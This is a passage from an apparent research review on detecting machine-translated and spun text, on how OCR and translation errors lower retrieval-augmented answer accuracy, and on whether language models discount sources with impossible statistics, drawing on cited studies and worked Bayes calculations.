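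On 4,000 such sentences, half human and half machine-translated from French, the method was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method. Accuracy rose to 83.4% on sentences that had already been translated into French and back. Both results depended on using French for the test as well, but someone checking a web page rarely knows which language it was translated from. When the test used Spanish instead, accuracy fell to about 65% on the translations and 71% on the round-trip sentences.

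Nguyen-Son and colleagues also used Google for both the original translation and the test, and left other systems for future work. The idea depends on the system's output changing little after the first pass. In Kopanov and Atanasova's later experiment, this held for only one of the three language models.

### An index of translated style

Most detectors give a yes or no. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, argue that translated style is a matter of degree, since a translation can read naturally and an original can read stiffly. Their index compares two small language models. They trained one on deliberately literal translations and the other on idiomatic translations of the same passages. For a source text *x* and a translation *y*, the index is

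T-index(*y* | *x*) = log P_literal(*y* | *x*) − log P_idiomatic(*y* | *x*)

Suppose the literal model gives a sentence a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and the idiomatic model gives it 10⁻³². The ratio is 100, and the index, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.6. Both probabilities are tiny because any particular sentence is improbable, but features unrelated to style, such as subject or genre, affect both probabilities about equally and roughly cancel out.

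This is a likelihood ratio like those in the previous section, but it measures how strongly the wording indicates that the text is a literal translation rather than an idiomatic one, not how strongly the page supports any fact it reports.

Liu and colleagues trained the two models on Chinese translations of *Oliver Twist*. The index then distinguished literal from idiomatic translations 95.8% of the time on other passages from the novel, and at least 90.5% of the time on other English texts and with another translator. Its accuracy was 79% for German and 82% for French. A conventional classifier scored 95% on *Oliver Twist* but only 57% for German and 61% for French. The comparison somewhat favors the index, because the researchers picked the best cut-off for it on each test set.

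Ordinary machine translations were harder to rank than these deliberately extreme ones, for people as well as for the index. When all five judges agreed on which of two translations sounded more translated, the best versions of the index matched their choice 84.6% of the time. When the judges split three to two, the index matched the majority's choice 56% to 69% of the time, depending on its training. The index also needs the source text, which an assistant that finds a translated page usually doesn't have. An assistant that did have the source text could check the details against it directly.

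### What general language models noticed

The studies so far used specially built detectors, but an assistant that reads web pages normally relies on its own judgement. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) tested that judgement in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 single translated sentences, without the originals, and asked whether a person or a machine had translated each one. The human translations came from European Union law, World Health Organization medical courses, a conversational dataset and a standard translation benchmark. Up to seven systems, including the three models, machine-translated the same source sentences.

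The table gives the range across the three models when they had no examples to learn from.

| Sentences | Machine translations flagged as machine | Human translations flagged as machine |
|---|---|---|
| English, law | 16–23% | 26–32% |
| English, medical | 15–17% | 10–14% |
| English, conversation | 14–30% | 17–20% |
| Spanish, law | 57–60% | 12–16% |
| Spanish, medical | 56–59% | 18–21% |
| Afrikaans, two sets | 23–33% | 18–22% |
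| Swahili, two sets | 14–46% | 17–27% |

In English, the models flagged 14% to 30% of the machine translations and correctly recognised 68% to 90% of the human ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues describe this as reliable recognition of human text combined with a failure to flag machine text. That description is generous, because a program that always answered "human" would recognise 100% of human translations, and the models were doing something close to that. On English law, all three models flagged human translations more often than machine ones, so a flag there was slight evidence that a person had translated the text.

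The Spanish results look much better, but they did not hold up when the researchers added six labelled examples to the prompt. The models then flagged fewer machine translations (25% to 41%) and more human translations (33% to 39%), so they could hardly tell the two apart. Yemanberhan and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to sensitivity to the prompt. Adding examples made no consistent difference in the other languages.

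All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. These may well do better, but the translations they have to recognise are also improving.

Training helped to a limited extent. The researchers trained two smaller language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, for English and Spanish on 110,000 labelled sentences of European Union law. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine translations that a classifier identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. On single English sentences, the classifiers scored 66% and 71% on law but only 51% and 52% on medical text, where they wrongly labelled about two-thirds of the human translations as machine-translated.

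Longer passages usually made the task easier. With up to 300 tokens, typically two to five sentences, scores on English medical text rose to 74% and 86%, though XLM-R's score on English legal text fell from 71% to 66%. The best result in any language was 97%, for Afrikaans, but there the researchers used a different training set and tested only translation systems that the classifier had seen in training.

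The classifiers also learned patterns specific to the translation systems in their training data. They caught fewer translations by GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, which were not in that data, than by the four systems that were. The gap was 9 to 11 percentage points on single sentences and 6 to 12 on the longer passages. A classifier trained this year will presumably become less accurate as new translation systems appear.

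Bad translations were easier to spot than good ones. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted the machine translations by COMET, an automatic quality score that compares a translation with the source and a human version. When given examples, the three general models flagged about 45% of the low-quality translations, 25% of the middling ones and 16% of the best. A single wrong number barely changes scores of this kind, so a well-written translation with a wrong figure can land in the top group, where the models missed about five in six.

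### What a flag is worth

How much a flag means also depends on how common machine translations are among the pages an assistant reads. Claude Opus 4 did best on Spanish law, where it flagged 60% of machine translations and 12% of human ones. If 100 of every 1,000 translated texts were machine-translated, then at those rates Claude would flag 60 of them, along with 108 of the 900 human translations. Only 60 of the 168 flagged texts, or 36%, would be machine translations.

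The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.60 ÷ 0.12 = 5, so the posterior odds are 5 to 9. The next table repeats the calculation for other results in the study, each time with a prior of 10%.

| Detector and text | Machine flagged | Human flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged text is machine-translated |
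|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, English law | 23% | 26% | 0.9 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4, English medical | 16% | 10% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4, Spanish law | 60% | 12% | 5 | 36% |
| XLM-R, English medical, 300 tokens | 96.5% | 24.5% | 3.9 | 30% |
| mDeBERTa, Afrikaans benchmark, 300 tokens | 97.8% | 3.8% | 26 | 74% |

XLM-R catches nearly every machine translation of medical text but also flags a quarter of the human ones, so its flags are less reliable than Claude's on Spanish law. If half of the texts were machine translations, Claude's flags on Spanish law would be right 83% of the time.

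The 10% is an assumed share of machine translations among all translations. Yemanberhan and colleagues included no text originally written in the language, so their figures don't measure how often the models would flag an ordinary English article.

### Tortured phrases

Spun text is easier to recognize than machine-translated text because the thesaurus-based tools described earlier replace established terms word by word, producing phrases that a scientist familiar with the literature is very unlikely to write. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) gave that name to the results, which they had found in published research. In their examples, "ant colony" becomes "subterranean insect settlement", "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor", "naïve Bayes", a statistical method, becomes "innocent Bayes", and "random forests" becomes "irregular timberlands".

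Each known phrase can serve as a fingerprint. The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that grew out of this work, searches about 130 million scholarly papers for these fingerprints every week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). The site's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that some fingerprints match only an exact phrase, while others match if their words occur close together, for example within five words, which also catches slight variations.

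One match proves little, since a writer might choose a phrase like "enormous information" innocently. The site's *'Tortured Phrases' Detector* lists an article only if it contains at least five tortured phrases or one that is obvious. About 3% of the articles with at least one match meet that standard. People then read the listed articles and report their findings on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers.

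*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the screener had 6,545 fingerprints and had flagged 18,582 documents, about 2,900 of which publishers had retracted. By October 2023, it had flagged 11,945 documents. Retraction Watch's *'Cerebral torment'* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had withdrawn nearly 100 conference papers, including one in which "smart grids" had become "savvy lattices".

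The screener's flags still need checking. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues compared the screener with a new program that searches article text directly. Of the first 200 results they reviewed, 100 were correct matches by both, 48 were false positives and 52 were false negatives. They traced the false positives mainly to how the database indexes special characters and figures, and to faults in the screener's queries. A correct match shows only that the phrase is in the article, so someone still has to judge why it is there.

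A fixed list also misses phrases that nobody has reported yet. To find these, Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (*Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, 2024) hid each word in turn and had a language model trained on scientific papers predict it. If the model rated the actual word as very unlikely, they flagged the whole noun phrase around it. The method caught 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. It flagged "brain tumor", a correct term, and missed "convoluted neural system", which should be "convolutional neural network".

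Martel and colleagues used a small, older model. A current assistant has been trained on far more scientific text and would very probably recognise "counterfeit consciousness" at once, though there seems to be no published test of how often assistants notice such phrases while answering a question. Text reworded by newer language models is a different problem because it usually keeps established terms.

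### Is translated style a reason for distrust?

One objection to such detection is that a translated style is not evidence that a text is false. If assistants trusted a page less because it sounded translated, they would penalise people who write in a second language, and languages in which much of the available text is translated.

The first part of the objection is largely right. Valentini and colleagues' classifier flags nearly all *human* translations of parliamentary speeches, and there is no reason to think those speeches are less accurate in English than in Danish. Liu and colleagues note that translationese is not necessarily a defect, and that some translators deliberately keep a foreign flavour. A mildly literal translation can even be more faithful. Liu and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between their index and automatic measures of translation quality. Because good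 and bad translations share this style, it is weak evidence about which details are right.

The harm to writers is also plausible, although none of these studies measured how often detectors flag people writing in a second language. The nearest evidence concerns authors who rely on translation software. Cabanac and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 50 abstracts from a Chinese journal into English, then ran a detector of machine-generated text on them. It gave 36% of them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for being "fake". None of 50 English abstracts from respected mathematics journals scored that high at first, but 20% did after being translated into Chinese and back, although the research they described was the same.

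Rules meant to detect spun text can also flag correct translations. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues searched for names that don't match their abbreviations, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". The search also flagged "National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS)", which correctly translates a French institution's name but keeps its French initials. Most of the 5,048 documents they checked by hand were false positives, and foreign institutions were a common cause. These mistakes matter more now that publishers including IEEE, Springer Nature and Wiley use the screener.

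Weak detection makes the problem worse for smaller languages. On the conversational Swahili sentences, Claude Opus 4 flagged 37% of the machine translations and 17% of the human ones. At those rates, an assistant that dropped every flagged page would lose about a sixth of the human translations and keep nearly two-thirds of the machine ones. An English reader can generally find another page, but a Swahili reader may have only one on many subjects. Yemanberhan and colleagues warn that errors could disproportionately affect certain languages.

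Despite this objection, an assistant should not ignore translation altogether. Machine translation is a reason for caution about details such as large numbers, decimal points, transliterated names and the wording of quotations. The translation system may have changed these details, so this caution doesn't count against the author. It also doesn't apply to someone who wrote in English as a second language, because no translation system handled their figures. An assistant that suspects translation can fairly check those details or, better, look for the original. A label naming the source language, or a link to the original page, is much better evidence of translation than style.

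Tortured phrases are a partial exception. Several in one article suggest deliberate spinning, which also counts against the publisher. Cabanac and colleagues left open the possibility that uncorrected machine translation produced some of them, which is a good reason not to condemn an author over a single odd term. A later section covers whether models actually give less weight to a page after detecting such faults.

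### Spotting a wrong detail

Recognising that a text is a translation does little to help a model recognise a wrong detail in it. The methods above use function words, overlap between versions or the general style of a passage, and none of them checks whether a figure is right.

The round-trip test can show that a sentence looks machine-made, but not whether the translation is correct. Suppose the German "85,619 Stunden", which means 85.619 hours, is wrongly translated as "85,619 hours". A good system that translates the English into German and back will return "85,619 hours" again, so the test won't reveal the error.

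Flagging a whole passage also doesn't show which of its details survived the rewording. Cabanac and colleagues found a paper on heart valve surgery that included a reworded description of an electronic water-leak detector. In the original, the chip uses about 6 microamps, and a leak lowers the probe's resistance below a few hundred kilohms. The reworded version keeps the 6 microamps but gives the resistance as "less than one hundred, reduced to several kilo-ohms". The detector of machine-generated text gave the whole passage a score of 88%, which doesn't distinguish the intact figure from the garbled one.

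A rough calculation shows how little a flag adds. Suppose machine translations get one large number in five wrong, about the average in Tang and colleagues' tests between Chinese and English, and human translators get one in a hundred wrong. If 10% of translations are by machine, the chance that a given large number is wrong is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 2.9%. A flag as good as Claude's on Spanish law raises the chance that a translation is by machine to 36%, and the chance that the number is wrong to 7.8%. If a translation isn't flagged, the chance of a wrong number falls to 1.9%. The human error rate is a guess, but any low rate would give a similar result.

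An implausible detail can be far stronger evidence of an error than the style of the text. Anyone who knew what bridge repairs usually cost could tell that the "$12,375 million" bill was wrong, whether or not the prose sounded translated. But a reader can't spot a plausible wrong figure this way, however good they are at recognising translationese, and needs the original text or an independent source to find it.

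## How much does damaged text lower the accuracy of answers?

Answers are less accurate when the text they rely on contains scanning or translation errors, mainly when the errors affect words the question depends on. In a 2026 test on difficult business documents, answers from scanned text were correct about 16 percentage points less often than answers from clean text. On translated test questions, accuracy was roughly 6 to 11 points lower when the question contained a translation error.

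Damaged text can lead to a wrong answer because the search misses the page or because the model takes a wrong detail from it. If a scanner turns the surname "Whitlow" into "Whitiow", a keyword search for the name may miss the page, but the assistant can still use another page or say that it found nothing. If the scanner turns a cost of $12.375 million into $12.875 million, the search still finds the page, and the model reports the wrong cost with a citation.

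### Losing the page and misreading it

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both routes with OHRBench, a benchmark of 1,261 PDF documents from seven fields, including law, finance and newspapers. Annotators prepared clean text for every page, and GPT-4o wrote questions from it. The researchers dropped any question that a model could answer without the documents, because answers from memory would hide the effect of damaged text. That left 8,498 questions.

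They then ran several OCR programs on the same pages and calculated three scores out of 100. The retrieval score measures how much of the supporting passage appeared in the two highest-ranked chunks of text. For the reading score, the model received the right page, and the researchers compared the words of its answer with those of the correct answer. For the whole-system score, the model answered from whatever the search returned.

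| Text | Retrieval | Reading | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Even with the best OCR program, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the retrieval and reading scores each fell by about 15%, and the whole-system score fell by about 14%. If the retrieval and reading losses were independent, they would have lowered the whole-system score by about 28%. They evidently overlap, since a garbled passage is both harder to find and less useful once found. The retrieval score also falls when the search finds the right passage in garbled form, so the drop overstates how many pages the search missed.

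The answering models were small ones from 2024, which partly explains the low scores on clean text. The comparison between kinds of damage is less dated. Zhang and colleagues separated semantic noise, meaning recognition errors that change the content, from formatting noise, such as stray commands for bold type or a table written in a different markup language. To create semantic noise, they distorted the page images and ran OCR on them again. When semantic noise affected the supporting passages of more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and models lost nearly half their score. Formatting noise only slightly lowered scores on questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it lowered them by at most 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in reading.

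The researchers counted a passage as affected only if less than 95% of it survived. A passage of 100 characters with one wrong digit therefore counts as unaffected, even if that digit was the answer.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text, divided by the number of characters in the original. It gives every character the same weight. Suppose a scan of a 2,000-character page has one error, which changes a cost of $12.375 million to $12.875 million. The error rate is 0.05%, which is excellent, but any answer about the cost based on this scan will be wrong. Another scan of the page has 40 errors, all in ordinary words, such as "govemment" for "government". Its error rate is 40 times higher, but a model would very probably give the right cost.

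*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which OCR software reads every character correctly but drops the strikethrough. A contract requires delivery within 60 days, with a penalty of $2,000 a day. The earlier terms, 90 days and $5,000, are still on the page but struck through. The OCR output was "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The model could not tell which terms applied and attributed the confusion to "drafting errors" in the contract.

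Their benchmark contains 570 documents of 11 difficult types, plus ordinary ones for comparison. They processed the documents with ten OCR systems, and GPT-5 answered questions from the ten passages that the search ranked highest. The OCR score in the next table measures how closely the output matched a hand-checked transcription.

| Document type | Average OCR score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
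| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that run across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

Documents with watermarks and documents with meaningful formatting have similar OCR scores, but their answer scores differ by 37 points. Part of that gap comes from the choice of questions. For the formatting documents, the researchers wrote questions by hand about things like underlined or red text, which plain text can't show, while GPT-5 wrote the questions for most other types. The result is good evidence that OCR scores can fail to reflect a serious loss of information, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would run into one.

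Sun and colleagues also compared clean text with the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the OCR system with the best overall score, to see where the errors arose. On very long and very wide pages, such as receipts and project charts, the search found a smaller share of the needed evidence, down about 22 percentage points, and the share of correct answers fell by 20 to 22 points. Failed retrieval could account for nearly all of the loss in correct answers. On documents whose formatting carries meaning, retrieval fell by only 11 points but correct answers fell by 41, so the model usually had the passage and misread it. Pages with several columns had both problems, and retrieval fell by 20 points and correct answers by 32.

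Across all the types, GPT-5 answered 89.8% of questions correctly from clean text and 73.5% from OCR text. The gap stayed at about 16 or 17 points when the researchers changed how they split the documents into passages. The paper also reports a clean-text score of 100% for every type, which conflicts with the 89.8%, so the true gap may be larger.

### When the model already has the passage

*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) tested only misreading, without retrieval. Six open models, with 7 billion to 141 billion parameters, answered questions about passages from historical books and newspapers in English, French and German. Each model answered the same questions once from raw OCR text and once from a corrected version. The table shows how much each score fell with the raw text, as a range across the models.

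| Language | Similarity to the correct answer | Response contains the correct answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2–5% | 8–15% | 16–24% |
| French | 1–2% | 19–22% | 6–28% |
| German | 4–9% | 59–66% | 50–79% |

The similarity score compares embeddings, which barely change when a year is wrong, so that column alone makes OCR errors look almost harmless.

The other two columns probably overstate the harm. They require the exact characters, so a model that copies "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor) gets no credit, though any German reader would understand it. Exact match is especially unreliable because the models often replied in full sentences, and no model matched exactly on more than 20% of questions even with clean text. The German figures deserve little weight. Native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at 1.6 out of 5, apparently because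 the "corrected" text was still full of errors.

Piryani and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a model repair the text before answering, using Google's Gemma 2 on 513 English questions whose text people had also corrected by hand. Exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, compared with 16.8% for the hand-corrected text. But the share of responses that contained the correct answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. The paper's discussion says all the scores improved, but its table shows this drop. Most likely, Gemma restored some words and replaced others with clean-looking but wrong ones. Repairing the answer afterwards, without the passage, lowered every score.

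### Searching and reading page images

A system can also skip OCR and use image-based retrieval, which divides each page image into patches, computes an embedding for each patch and compares these with the embedding of the question. This should in principle work better on bad scans, because the characters don't have to be identified before the search.

In *Lost in OCR Translation?*, Most, Winjum and colleagues (2025) expected that result but found the opposite. They sorted 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy by visible damage and searched them with about 42,000 questions. The table shows how often the right document was among the top five results.

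| Condition of the page | Image-based | OCR by Nougat | OCR by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 41% | 30% | 64% |
| Good scan | 36% | 43% | 65% |
| Imperfect scan | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| Almost illegible | 31% | 30% | 59% |

With Llama's OCR, the search did only 5 points worse on almost illegible pages than on digital originals. The choice of OCR program made a much larger difference, 29 points on the worst pages. The image-based system scored higher on a different benchmark, 67% to 41%, but its developers had tuned it on data from that benchmark.

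The comparison is somewhat biased against images. The OCR model had 90 billion parameters, while the image model had 7 billion. Llama 3.3, which reads only text, wrote the questions, so it presumably worked from OCR output and could not write questions about details that OCR had lost. Most and colleagues also scored the final answers, but exact matches were below 1% for both approaches, so those scores are little help in comparing them.

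Sun and colleagues instead tested images at the reading stage. They kept the text-based search but gave GPT-5 pictures of the retrieved pages, and its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. The main exception was documents with meaningful formatting, where pictures raised accuracy from 40% to 52%. Newer models may well read images better, but for now the results support using text for most questions and the image when the formatting matters or the text looks wrong.

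### Translated text

The best measurement for translation comes from translated exam questions rather than web pages. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, used standard English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL had translated into other European languages. Eight models answered each question in English and in translation, and several automatic systems marked the translation errors. The researchers then fitted this model:

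Pr(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English original already had a fault, and E is 1 if the model answered the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability. With the other variables held constant, a translation error was associated with a drop in accuracy of 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which language model marked the errors. Among questions that the model answered correctly in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points.

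These averages combine harmless errors with errors that ruin a question. In one Slovenian maths problem, feet had become metres, so the calculation came out wrong. In a Danish question about stopping a vehicle, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time". A clumsy phrase elsewhere in either question would probably have made no difference. A drop of 10 points could mean that one error in ten makes a question unanswerable, or that most errors do slight harm, and the study's results don't show which.

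The study is also correlational. Harder questions might lead to both more translation errors and more wrong answers, although the adjustment for English results should remove much of that effect. The error marking was rough. The best annotator, GPT-5.2, scored 0.55 out of 1 for agreement with professional translators, and the other language models scored 0.23 or less.

Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, turned question answering into a test of the translation itself. A language model writes questions about the original or a trusted translation. A second step answers each one twice, from the trusted text and from the translation under test. The translation's score is the average similarity between the two answers:

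score = (1/n) × Σ similarity(answer from translation, answer from trusted text)

where n is the number of questions. On translated literary passages, the method picked the version that experts preferred up to 65.0% of the time, against 62.2% for the standard metric COMET and 50% for guessing. On French novels it did no better than guessing. Fernandes and colleagues were ranking translations, so they don't report how many answers a bad translation loses. They did find that the method usually worked better when the question writer could see the competing translations and ask about their differences. Questions written without that knowledge can easily miss the one detail that changed.

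Round-trip translation can leave text fluent while changing its meaning. Kopanov and Atanasova scored passages for fluency and for how much of the original meaning they kept. After ten round trips, 4o-mini averaged 0.88 for fluency but 0.53 for meaning, and Google Translate averaged 0.72 and 0.22. The meaning score is unreliable for single passages. One legal passage scored 0.89 although "eligible non-profit organizations" had become "any organization working in the interests of society". A model that read it would give the wrong answer about who qualifies. The study did not test question answering, so it does not show how often such mistakes occur.

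### Round-trip and spun pages in a RAG system

No published experiment seems to have put round-trip-translated pages into a RAG system and counted the wrong answers, so their effect has to be inferred, as does that of spun pages. Two studies come close. One of them, *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system* (2025), describes a system that machine-translates retrieved English passages into Korean, scores each translation for meaning, grammar and fluency, and passes the scores to the model along with the text. The system does this translation itself, and in only one direction, so the passages were not already damaged when it retrieved them.

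*Out of Style* (2025) applied round-trip translation to users' questions rather than sources. The share of responses with the right answer fell by 22% to 34% across four datasets, a larger drop than typing errors caused. These figures probably overstate the effect of a damaged page, because a damaged question misdirects the whole search, while a damaged page is only one of several that the model receives.

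Suppose a user asks what repairs to the Marsh Street bridge, the example from the first section, will cost. The round-trip version mentions a "March Street bridge", which is close enough for most searches, but misstates the cost as "$12,375 million". The spun version has the right figure but describes a "Swamp Street span", which a keyword search could easily miss. This suggests that spinning would harm retrieval more than reading, while round-trip translation would do the opposite. A search based on embeddings would narrow the difference.

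### Can a better model read through the damage?

There is good evidence that language models can answer questions from very noisy text. In the English part of MultiOCR-QA, the raw text had an average character error rate of 9.9%, and the average answer was two words long, or roughly 12 characters. If each character's errors were independent, only 0.901¹², or about 29%, of the answers would have survived intact. Yet the models' responses contained the correct answer only 8% to 15% less often than with corrected text. Part of the difference arises because real errors cluster and some answers appear more than once in a passage, but the models must also have repaired many words. Sun and colleagues likewise credit GPT-5 with filling gaps in watermarked documents from context.

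A copy of Piryani and colleagues' paper shows how much repairing damaged text depends on context. It lists one model's English score with raw text as 08.42, next to a stated fall of 3.51% from 50.18, so the score must be 48.42. It also gives the size of the dataset as 50,079 questions in one place, but the counts for the three languages add up to 60,079. A reader can correct both numbers because the paper includes other figures to check them against. Without the counts for each language, 50,079 would have looked normal.

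Larger models seem to help less when errors change a passage's content than when they affect its formatting. Zhang and colleagues compared the 7-billion and 72-billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 on questions whose supporting passages had OCR errors. Compared with the smaller model, the larger one correctly answered an extra 9.4% of all questions despite formatting noise, and an extra 3.5% despite semantic noise, which changes the content.

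Even a much more capable model can only guess at a lost detail that cannot be inferred from the page or the model's training. This limit follows from the data processing inequality. None of these studies tests it directly, because none reports separate results for answers that context could restore and answers that it could not. The limit would be easy to miss in an average score. If context can restore nine damaged answers in ten, a model that repairs all nine scores 90%, and even a better model can only guess at the tenth.

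## Do models give less weight to sources with visible faults?

Language models sometimes give less weight to sources with visible faults, but they usually reduce it too little. They can often name a fault when asked about it directly, yet give the source nearly full weight when using it to answer a different question. No published study seems to have tested this on scanned or machine-translated pages. The closest are two studies from 2026, one using messages that contained impossible statistics and the other using records with part of an identifier missing.

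### An analyst with impossible statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models act as an assistant in a workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82% and a contact at another company says 80%, but the firm's own analyst says 49%. The model has to give a single estimate. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

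Pradhan and Goley then varied how the analyst presented the figure. The bare version gives only the estimate. A fuller version describes a sensible method, using 18 months of records for 2,400 accounts, and adds a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 52% to show how far off the estimate might be by chance. The impossible version keeps the same description but narrows the interval to 48.97% to 49.03%, which would require more than 10 million accounts. They also tested the sensible method without statistics, and a method described in technical terms that don't suit the task.

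They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index (SPI):

SPI = (ŷ − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three figures. In the example, a is 49 and c is 82.3. If the model answers 60%, the index is (60 − 82.3) ÷ (49 − 82.3) = 0.67. A model that ignored the analyst's figure would score 0, and a model that adopted it would score 1.

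When nobody agreed with the analyst, the six models averaged about 0.11 for the bare claim, 0.56 for the sensible method with valid statistics and 0.51 for the same method with impossible ones. Much of the rise came from the description of the method. To isolate the effect of the statistics, Pradhan and Goley compared how much the two kinds added to the method alone:

(impossible − method only) ÷ (valid − method only) ≈ 0.74

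Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For a careful reader, this figure would be zero or below, since an impossible interval is no better than no interval. The unsuitable technical terms had hardly any influence, so the models did respond to whether the method sounded right for the task, but much less to whether the numbers were possible.

### What the models noticed when asked

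Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's message on its own and asked it to review the statistics. The models criticised every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw.

The flaws in the other two scenarios take more knowledge to spot. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect. But the experiment splits 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can happen in 3,432 ways, so a test that compares all the possible splits can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data. These measurements are too noisy for a correlation above about 0.75, and the valid version of the message gives 0.71.

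The next table compares how often the models named each flaw with how much influence the analyst had. Influence is the analyst's share of the four sources' total effect on the estimate, averaged over the six models. Equal weighting would give 25%.

| Scenario | Reviews that named the flaw | Influence, method only | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
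| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Advertising return | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Disease prevalence | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

The scenarios behind the overall figure of 74% differ widely. On customer retention, where nearly every review caught the flaw, impossible statistics added less than a third as much influence as valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they added no influence beyond that of the method alone, which is how Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader should treat them. A reader who suspected the analyst of inventing the interval should trust the analyst less than if there had been no statistics.

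The advertising result is poor evidence that models notice flaws without discounting the source, because the models hardly ever recognised the flaw. The disease scenario is much better evidence. Five of the six models named the flaw in 75% to 97% of their reviews, but the impossible correlation still gave the analyst more influence than the realistic one, apparently because the models treated it as a very good result.

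One possible explanation is anchoring, in which a precise number pulls an estimate towards itself, whether or not anyone believes the number. To test this, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. The models chose the analyst 76% to 100% of the time when the statistics were impossible, compared with 7% to 36% for the bare claim, a difference that anchoring can't explain.

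### Faults that models noted and then overlooked

Five of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Another model judged whether this reasoning questioned the impossible statistic and whether it still endorsed the analyst.

On customer retention, the models questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of their chains, although they had caught it in at least 95% of their reviews. In the other two scenarios, they questioned the statistic in at most 6.3% of chains. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of cases on customer retention and in 84% to 96% on advertising.

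In one chain, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. In the disease scenario, it suggested that the correlation of 0.97 might indicate a faulty model, then cited it as a reason to trust the analyst. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, remarked that an interval looked too precise and continued "assuming it's correct".

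Usually the model doesn't check the figure while working on another task. Less often, it notices the problem but still gives the source full credit. On customer retention, about 85% of Opus 4.5's chains never questioned the interval, and about 10% questioned it but still endorsed the analyst.

The exact rates are uncertain. When one of the researchers labelled 100 chains by hand, the judge missed 11 in which the researcher saw questioning and flagged 8 in which the researcher saw none. A model's written reasoning may also leave out considerations that affected its answer. But the main result doesn't depend on the chains, because the four models that could answer without reasoning gave impossible statistics similar weight with it on or off.

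### Looking inside two models

Pradhan and Goley also examined the activations of two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect a particular distinction from those numbers. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning the wording of one message.

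Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that distinguished suitable from unsuitable methods scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Probes that distinguished possible from impossible statistics scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the model was given the analyst's claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 when it was given all four sources.

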